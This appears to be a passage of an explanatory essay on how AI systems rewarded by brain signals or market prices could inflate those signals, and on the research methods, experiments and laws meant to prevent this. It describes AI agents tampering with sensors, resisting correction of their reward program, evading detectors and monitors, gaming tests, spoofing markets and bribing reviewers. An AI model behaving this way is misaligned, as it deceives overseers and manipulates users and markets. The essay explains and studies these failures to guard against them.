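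The correction is only as accurate as the AI's model of how the signal arises. If the AI believes that flicker adds 1 rather than 3, it corrects the 7 to a 6 and shows the flickering picture after all. When it searches thousands of pictures, it will tend to choose those whose inflating effect it underestimates most. The AI can't detect this mistake from the readings, because a 7 fits both a liking of 4 inflated by 3 and an uninflated liking of 7. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to supply this part of the model, since the AI never observes the true value. Price impact is easier to estimate, because a trader can place small orders and watch how the price moves. Even so, in the simulation by Tsaknaki and colleagues, strategies based on estimates from 500 orders lost money.

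### Evidence that the AI can forge

Everitt and Hutter developed a version of this idea called *value reinforcement learning*, in which the AI uses rewards to learn what its designers value. They show that this alone does not remove the incentive to manipulate the reward signal. For example, a chess AI might be unsure what its designers want. It believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is bad, worth −1, and a one-third chance that losing is good, worth 1. Any other result is worth 0. The expected value of losing is therefore −1/3. But if the AI loses on purpose, sets its sensor to report 1, and treats that report as genuine evidence, it will conclude that losing was good. The AI expects this, so it prefers to lose.

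Their remedy is to forbid any action after which the AI expects rewards that don't match its beliefs about value. The AI is certain that the altered sensor will show 1, but it believes there is only a one-third chance that losing deserves a 1. The action is therefore forbidden, and the AI goes back to comparing 0 with −1/3. In a toy test with 20 possible states, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum. The restricted agent could usually choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

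An advantage is that the AI doesn't need a list of forbidden tricks, but it does need accurate initial beliefs about value. Everitt and Hutter got these from a couple of states where they knew the signal was accurate. A headset maker might use a supervised calibration session for this, and a trading firm might use prices from before the AI had any money. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that what people value stays fixed. If months of gambling streams give a viewer a real taste for gambling, a high reading is accurate, so there is no distortion to subtract.

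An AI may also try to replace the decoder that reads the headset. Designers can discourage this by having the AI judge future situations with its current decoder, so that it would gain nothing from a broken decoder that reports the maximum. But such an AI may also resist repairs to the decoder. In a small grid world that Everitt and colleagues describe, the reward program wrongly favours rocks over diamonds until the agent passes a user who corrects the program. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores this effect accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

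Ignoring those changes works only if the reward program affects nothing else. That is doubtful in a market, because traders who know what an AI is rewarded for will adjust their bids. The AI could then gain by changing its reward program to mislead them.

### Which arrow creates the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* shows how an AI's choices can affect its reward. It has a square for each decision, a circle for each thing that might change and a diamond for the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. For a video app, the main paths would be:

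- clip → enjoyment → brain activity → reward
- clip → alarm → brain activity → reward
- clip → viewer's tastes → later brain activity → later reward

An AI has a reason to influence something, other than to gather information, only if that thing lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effect along it could be zero.

Deleting the arrow from brain activity to reward would remove the AI's incentive to alarm people, but also its incentive to please them. The troublesome arrow runs from the clip to alarm, and designers can't delete it because some clips are alarming. A share price has the same problem, because the AI can raise it by improving service, which increases profits, or directly by buying shares.

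Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose calculating the reward as if the AI could not influence the "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Their examples include a user's preferences and the market price of an asset. The designers work out how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour, and score the AI's actions as if it had developed that way.

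In the gambling-stream example, the default might be an app that picks clips at random. If the viewer would have kept their original tastes with that app, two gambling streams score −4 and two documentaries score 8, so the AI has no reason to turn the viewer into a gambler. If a friend introduces the viewer to gambling, the AI can adapt to the new taste.

A path-specific agent can look callous. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point for going the long way round, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, while a path-specific agent goes the long way. But if the path-specific agent knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path, because it no longer has anything to gain from pushing.

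Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. It lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations changed users a little, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore enough only if the AI doesn't change them harmfully by accident.

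For prices, Mizuta's simulation shows roughly what this might achieve. When the AI's trades could not move the price, it stopped pumping and dumping and just bought cheap shares. An AI trained that way would also ignore the high cost of large orders, unless its designers deducted that cost separately. The harder problem for both signals is estimating what would have happened without the AI's influence. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't reveal these effects when the AI acts over more than one step, so designers need a trustworthy simulation of the viewer or the market.

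### Asking about an action the AI did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the AI takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the AI picks two actions independently using the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. Randomising decisions plays a similar role in decision markets.

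Suppose an AI works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor's honest score is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever score the AI receives.

| | Score when the AI asks about the action it took | Average score when it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 5 |

With separate actions, tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still scores higher. This fails if tampering raises only the score for tampering itself. Questions about tampering would then average 5 and questions about working 1. Working would score higher only if the AI tampered in fewer than one step in ten. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise only their own scores "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that the method can still work while they are rare.

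In the main experiment, an agent collected apples in a 3D world. The software stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
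| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. Separating the actions then removed the rest of the excess tampering. The detector had worked well on an agent not trained against it, but the new agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the agents had a far better supervisor than most people could be. The results are averages of only two training runs.

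An app that uses a headset could play one clip and measure the viewer's response to a description of another. If the first clip improves the viewer's mood and so raises every response equally, the app gains nothing. But a gambling stream may raise the response to gambling streams in particular, which is the self-aggrandising case. In a decision market, the AI would gain nothing from a trade that raised the prices of all options equally, but buying bus-lane contracts raises only the price of the bus lane. Decoupling also makes supervision harder, because people have to judge actions whose results they never see.

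### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some manipulation takes several steps. A chatbot might lower someone's expectations and then collect reward by exceeding them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an AI to care only about its current step. An overseer makes up for the lost foresight by judging how useful each action looks for the future. In state s, the AI picks the action a that maximises

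immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer must give the approval without seeing how the action turns out. The AI then has no incentive to influence anything after the current step, since no later reward counts towards its present choice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of proper tests.
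- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary training, the model hinted at nationality by describing the same finances in a kinder or harsher tone, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA it did not.
- **Pushing boxes.** An agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera and pushed in two. With MONA it pushed in one.

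*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the released data for a neural-network version of the box task. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from software that had learned from examples. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. It may have needed more training, since Heath trained it for 1,536 steps and the original researchers used about a million. It also had few chances to cheat because it rarely finished the task.

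MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only a single step. Under MONA, a chatbot rewarded for brain activity would have no reason to lower the user's expectations in advance, but it could still flatter the user in every message. If the approval came from the user's brain response to a proposed plan, the AI would have a reason to make its plans sound exciting. A trading AI rewarded only when it sells would not learn to buy for 18 steps and then sell in three, because the purchases would get no credit for the later sale. An AI rewarded for the price level would still buy, because each purchase earns a reward immediately.

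Farquhar and colleagues also consider using a prediction market to give the approval. Traders might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid the price up. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating. The researchers saw a similar problem when they set approval by having another model finish the loan task and checking the result. The AI learned to pass hints to that model.

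MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch.

### Limiting how hard the AI pushes

Designers can also leave the flawed signal in place and limit how hard the AI maximises it. A KL penalty does this by keeping the AI close to an earlier policy, although it can fail when the signal's errors are heavy-tailed. The penalty also discourages new behaviour, whether good or bad.

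Under *quantilisation*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, the AI takes the options that a trusted source would produce, ranks them by the signal, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of searching for the best. Any kind of harm is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was with the trusted source.

The brain decoder described earlier hugely overrates one clip in 1,000. Out of 10,000 clips, the one with the highest reading is worth about 0 on average. If the AI quantilises, picking at random from the top 1%, about 10 of the 100 candidates are glitches and the other 90 are excellent, so the average value is about 2.4. With a perfect decoder, the best clip would be worth about 3.9 and a random pick from the top 1% about 2.7, so quantilising would lower the average value by about 1.2.

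The method depends on the trusted source being safe and on the AI not choosing too often. Suppose one in 10,000 orders from human traders is manipulative. An AI that picks at random from the top 1% of those traders' orders would manipulate the market at most once in 100 orders, on average. If it places thousands of orders a day, that could still mean dozens of manipulations a day.

A *cap* on the reward gives the AI no reason to seek extreme readings, but it can also lead the AI to put less effort into serving people. In the earlier example of an AI that splits its effort, the signal is √x + 3√y, where x is the effort it puts into serving people and y is the effort it puts into moving the signal. Without a cap, the AI gives people a value of 0.32. If the reward stops rising once the signal reaches 1, and there is a small penalty for effort, the AI does best by reaching 1 with as little effort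 as possible. It then chooses x = 0.01 and y = 0.09, which gives people a value of only 0.1. When the signal is a market price, a cap can reduce the damage without eliminating it. The share-buying AI buys 5,000 shares instead of 10,000 if it gets no reward for a price rise beyond 50 cents.

Designers could also penalise the AI for changing people's preferences. In the gambling example, each evening after the change earns the AI 8 points more than a documentary would, so a penalty of less than 8 per evening would fail if the AI planned far enough ahead. A larger penalty would also stop the AI from introducing someone to opera. If the penalty measures any movement away from a person's original tastes, the AI also has an incentive to prevent changes caused by friends or by growing older. A path-specific objective avoids that problem. The penalty also requires measuring tastes, and the AI could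 exploit any errors in that measurement too.

For a market price, the equivalent is to penalise the AI for moving the price. This is more practical because designers can check the AI's orders, but it also discourages honest trades that make the price more accurate.

### Combining a brain signal, a price and a stated judgement

Averaging several signals might cancel out some of their errors if each has different weaknesses. Suppose the value of an option and the error in each signal have the same variance. With one signal, half of any apparent gain is real on average. With the average of three signals whose errors are independent, three-quarters is real. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the real share falls to 54%.

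Some errors are probably close to independent. A loose electrode doesn't affect a share price, and a panic on the stock exchange doesn't change how a survey respondent reads a question. Combining signals is a sensible protection against accidents like these.

An AI that maximises the average of three signals will push whichever is easiest to move. Designers could instead require each option to pass on all three. If a bad option has a 10% chance of passing on each signal and the errors are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on all three. But an AI that searches 10,000 bad options will still find about ten that pass. The rule also rejects good options that don't register on one of the signals. For example, a quieter street may please everyone who lives there without affecting any share price.

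Persuasion is a more serious problem because it biases the signals in the same direction. Suppose an AI writes a moving but false advertisement for a vitamin pill. Viewers' brains respond to the story, viewers tell a survey that they want the pill, and enough of them buy it to raise the manufacturer's share price. All three signals rise because they depend on the same mistaken belief. The drug that makes people want only the drug would also raise all three.

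A stated judgement adds the most when it comes from someone the message hasn't reached, or from the buyer a year later, after they have had time to see whether the pill works. Measuring the same viewer's response with a headset, a survey and a purchase gives much less protection than three independent signals would.

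## Can the people or the market behind the signal be kept apart from the AI?

If designers can't remove an AI's incentive to inflate its signal, they can try to keep the AI away from the people or the market that produce the signal. A video app could learn from brain recordings that researchers made before training began. A company that rewards an AI for its share price could ban the AI from trading the shares.

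### Old recordings, outside judges and live users

An AI can't change a recording that researchers made last year. Santaniello's robot, which learned from stored fNIRS data, couldn't bore or distract the people who had worn the sensors. But stored recordings cover only people's reactions to what they saw at the time. When an AI makes a new clip, a model has to predict how people would react to it, and the AI can search for clips that the model gets wrong.

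If the signal comes from a user who wears a headset every day, the AI can influence that user for months. A company could instead scan paid volunteers who have never used the app, show each of them a few new clips once, and reward the AI for their average response. The AI couldn't then learn any one volunteer's weaknesses or gradually change their tastes, but it could still make clips that startle almost everyone.

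| Source of the brain signal | How the AI can influence it | What it reveals about a new clip |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings made before training | It can't | Nothing directly, so a model has to guess |
| Outside judges, each used once | Through the clips they judge | A first reaction |
| Users with headsets | Through every clip, for months | Each user's reaction, including to later clips |

Outside judges would miss slow harm, since they might enjoy a clip that becomes a compulsion after a month of daily viewing. To detect this, the company could randomly assign some users to an ordinary version of the app. If users of the AI's version came to respond much more strongly to gambling streams than the others did, the AI would be the likely cause.

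Judges also can't represent each user's own circumstances, so an AI rewarded through them would learn to please an average viewer.

### Checking a predictor on new people

If an AI earns reward for predicted brain activity, an auditor can scan new volunteers and compare the predictions with their real responses. The auditor should concentrate on the clips with the highest predictions. In the earlier example of a decoder with rare, huge errors, a glitch affected one clip in 1,000. A random sample of 100 from 10,000 clips would contain no glitches about 90% of the time, while nearly all of the ten clips with the highest predictions would have one.

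Such audits would be small. One on the scale of Genevsky and colleagues' experiments would cover about 35 clips, while an app might generate thousands a day.

A company can also spoil an audit by using it to choose between versions of its AI. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company audits 20 bad versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, even with new volunteers each time. Auditing the version that passed again on another group would catch most of these cases, unless the company repeated the whole process until a version passed twice.

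Even a perfect audit checks only whether the predicted brain activity is real. A clip that really frightens people would pass.

### Giving someone else the decoder

A separate organisation could run the decoder and send the AI only a score for each clip. The AI would then have to break into that organisation's computers to overwrite the score.

This would also make the decoder's mistakes harder to find. An AI that receives only scores can't calculate the effect of every small change to a picture, as Bladon and Bent did with TRIBE v2, so it has to experiment. Experimenting can still work, as Ponce and colleagues' search with a monkey's neuron showed. So the organisation would have to limit how many clips the AI can submit, which would also slow the AI's learning about what people like.

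### What a trading ban leaves open

A ban on trading would have to cover the company that runs the AI, its subsidiaries and anyone who trades on their behalf. Otherwise, the AI could ask one of them to buy the shares.

The AI could also raise the price without trading, by announcing good news, hiding bad news, or launching a product that sells well now and harms customers later. The legal scholar Tom Lin, whose work The Regulatory Review discusses in *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, warns that anyone with a laptop or phone can use AI bots to spread false stories that damage a company's share price. Designers can't just ban announcements and new products, because a company needs them to serve its customers.

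Closing one route may lead the AI to use another more. In the earlier example of an AI that splits its effort, add a second way to move the signal directly:

S = √x + 2√y + 2√z

Here the AI spends effort x on serving people, y on trading and z on misleading announcements. The value to people is √x, as before.

| | Serving people | Trading | Announcements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading allowed | 11% | 44% | 44% | 0.33 |
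| Trading banned | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.45 |

The ban helps, but most of the effort that went into trading now goes into announcements. If the company could stop those too, the value would rise to 1.

In a prediction market, an AI could also approach the people whose reports determine the payouts, even without a trading account. Bettors threatened one such person, the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian. According to Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality*, Fabian considered his report a minor update, but it had become central to settling a bet worth more than $23 million. Goodell Ugalde recommends stronger protection for people who produce such information.

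### Limits, averages and later results

An exchange could let the AI trade but limit how much it can hold. Lizka V (2021) points out in *Issues with futarchy* that limits on everyone's holdings have drawbacks. A high limit still leaves rich traders with much more influence than poor ones, while a low limit can worsen errors such as the favourite–longshot bias. A low limit also restricts the traders who would correct a manipulated price.

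Deep markets, in which many people trade large amounts, cost more to manipulate. They exist for the shares of big companies and for major elections, but hardly anyone would bet on whether a chatbot gave one particular user good advice.

Averaging a price over time reduces the effect of a brief push on it, as it did for Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, but it helps much less when the push lasts for weeks, as some of Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes did.

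A city could also reward the AI for a later result, such as journey times a year after a bus lane opens, instead of for the price. The AI would then gain nothing from a high price alone. But it would have to wait for its reward, and traders who forecast distant results have less reason to correct mistakes. Lizka V gives the example of a price that is wrong by 10%. A trader who earns 10% by correcting it gets a good return if the bet settles in a year, but only about 0.5% a year if it settles in 20 years.

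The AI could also influence the later result. Lizka V suggests that if the result is a poll asking people how well they feel, firms might bribe pollsters or run social media campaigns to change what people understand by "well". A measure that is harder to corrupt, such as life expectancy, leaves out more of what people care about.

### Gatekeepers for market decisions

Some online organisations issue tokens that people trade much like shares. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers an organisation that adopts a proposal if its token trades at least 2% higher in the market conditional on adoption than in the market conditional on rejection. One attack on this rule requires no trading.

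Suppose a firm that helps keep an organisation's token easy to trade asks the organisation for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000. The token would be worth $1 if the organisation rejects the proposal, and traders expect it to be worth 99 cents if the organisation pays, so the proposal fails.

The firm then threatens to withdraw its existing services if the organisation refuses. Traders now expect the token to be worth 96.5 cents after a refusal. The proposal passes if the other price is at least

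96.5 × 1.02 = 98.4 cents

and 99 cents is enough. The traders have made no mistake, because paying really is better than refusing once the firm has made a credible threat. The firm gets $400,000 more than its services are worth and doesn't have to carry out the threat. An AI that was good at finding ways to damage an organisation could do this repeatedly.

The proposed fix is for human reviewers to reject or penalise proposals that come with threats. According to the analysis, reviewers are the only known defence against all the attacks it describes. But the organisation then has to trust the reviewers, who could approve their own harmful proposals and block rival ones. An AI would also have a reason to persuade or bribe a few reviewers instead of a whole market.

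One reader replied that the danger may be mostly theoretical. If the organisation gave in to such a demand, traders would expect more demands and might value the token 5% to 10% lower. At 95 cents, the grant would fail. The analyst thought this reply worked better against threats than against some other attacks, but a big enough threat would still succeed. For example, if refusing would cut the token to 90 cents, the proposal would need only 91.8 cents to pass.

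### Training a trader not to spoof

*Spoofing* is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, usually to give a false impression of demand. A firm could train an AI not to spoof instead of banning it from trading. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested this approach in a simulated market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that watched the list of open orders.

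Byrd first programmed a trader to spoof and used its behaviour to train a detector. The detector scored sequences of 20 consecutive actions between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that looked more like spoofing. Byrd then replaced the programmed trader with a reinforcement learning agent and rewarded it for profit, minus a small cost for each request to the exchange. The agent learned to spoof without being told to.

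Byrd then used the detector to discourage this in two ways. One reduced the agent's reward r for a profitable sale according to the detector's score D:

r′ = r × (1 − D)

The other left the reward unchanged and made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score. The table shows average results per simulated day.

| Trader | Its profit | Detector's score | Result for the fast traders |
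|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to trade honestly | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent that could not cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learning agent with no guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning agent with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learning agent with guided choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The guided agents earned about a third as much profit as the unguided agent, while their detector scores fell by at least 90%. Byrd concludes that they stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

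The other figures give some reason for doubt. The guided agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest trader, and the fast traders lost about 50 times as much to them. The agents may have found legitimate strategies the honest trader lacked, or ways of misleading the fast traders that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd measured spoofing by the detector's score, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Byrd acknowledges that the method prevents only behaviour the detector recognises, and suggests using several detectors together. In an earlier experiment Byrd cites, a spoofing program learned to evade a detector by making its orders look like ordinary market-making.

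### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some of the influence that an AI might use to raise a brain signal. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
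3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better human feedback. An app that learned from headset readings to make viewers anxious could also fall under the ban. Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions that machine–brain interfaces could make manipulation easier, and it also covers harm that builds up over time.

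But the ban does not cover every way of inflating a brain signal. An app that showed mildly alarming clips would probably not cause significant harm, and the European Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly. The ban does not apply to ordinary lawful advertising, and it may not apply if manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore could not normally reward an AI for the happiness that headsets detect in its staff. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, which brings extra duties.

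The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment kept all the rules already in force but delayed the duties for this kind of high-risk system by 16 months, to December 2027. It also added two bans that take effect on 2 December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the new bans concern sexual imagery and that the existing ban on manipulative techniques remains.

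### Rules on brain data

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal and addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the Recommendation is not legally binding.

The United States has no federal law specifically about brain data, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana have their own laws, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that Vermont also gives some protection. These laws differ in ways that matter for an AI's reward:

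- **Connecticut** generally allows companies to process brain data only if this is reasonably necessary or the person consents, as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains.
- **Montana** has detailed requirements for express consent, including for marketing and research.
- **Colorado** protects brain data that companies use, or intend to use, to identify people, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. A headset that only rewards an AI might fall outside that definition.

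California went further for workplaces with a law enacted on 30 September 2026. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' brain data or infer their emotions. The law has an exception for safety, and the maximum civil penalty is only $500 per violation. The governor vetoed a broader ban on selling sensitive personal data, calling it "a step too far".

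These laws can also keep an AI from getting the signal it maximises, by making live brain data harder to collect. They protect users less once they agree to wear a headset, because the laws regulate what companies do with the data, not how an AI changes the users' brain activity.

The consent rules may not apply to predictions from a brain encoding model, because nobody measures the viewer. California's definition of brain data, for instance, excludes information inferred from other kinds of data. A company could therefore avoid the rules by switching from live readings to predictions, which are easier for an AI to exploit.

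### Market manipulation without a manipulator

American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it. Byrd cites guidance from the American futures regulator that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. If an AI discovers spoofing by itself, its owner may not have broken the law against it.

Other rules against market manipulation raise the same problem. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* argues that they assume somebody intends to mislead the market. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) adds that intent is harder to analyse when no individual formed it. A company that told its AI to place false orders would be easier to prosecute than one that only rewarded its AI for a high share price.

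*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* warns that AI traders in Europe could also learn to abuse markets without any human intending it. In *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) says it plans to scrutinise opaque trading systems more closely than well-governed ones. That could help catch manipulation early, without waiting for a court to rule on intent.

### Which signal is more exposed?

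| | Brain signal | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence it | Mainly whoever controls what the person sees and hears | Anyone with money to trade, an audience or access to the resolution source |
| Cost to the AI | Very little for another clip or message | Higher for trades in busy markets, but very little for a false post |
| Who might resist | The user, if they notice | Traders who can profit by correcting the price |
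| What outsiders can see | Usually nothing, because the readings are private | Prices and often trades, but not always who traded or why |

Fewer parties can influence a brain signal than a market price, but the AI is usually one of them. An app has to affect its viewers' brains to entertain them, but an AI can serve a company's customers without trading the company's shares. Designers can therefore ban trading more easily than they can stop an app from influencing its users.

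A large company's share price is probably harder for an AI to influence than a brain signal, because trades that move the price are expensive and leave more evidence. Dai and colleagues could look for suspicious Bitcoin trades because they had data on the exchange's prices and the bettors' profits. But a decision market with six traders may be almost as easy to influence as a headset reading, and few people would be watching it.

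An app could also influence millions of users at once, each in a slightly different way. Users wouldn't see each other's readings, so people outside the company probably wouldn't notice a pattern. Independent auditors could look for one if the company shared its recordings, but that would give more people access to the private brain data that the new laws are meant to protect.
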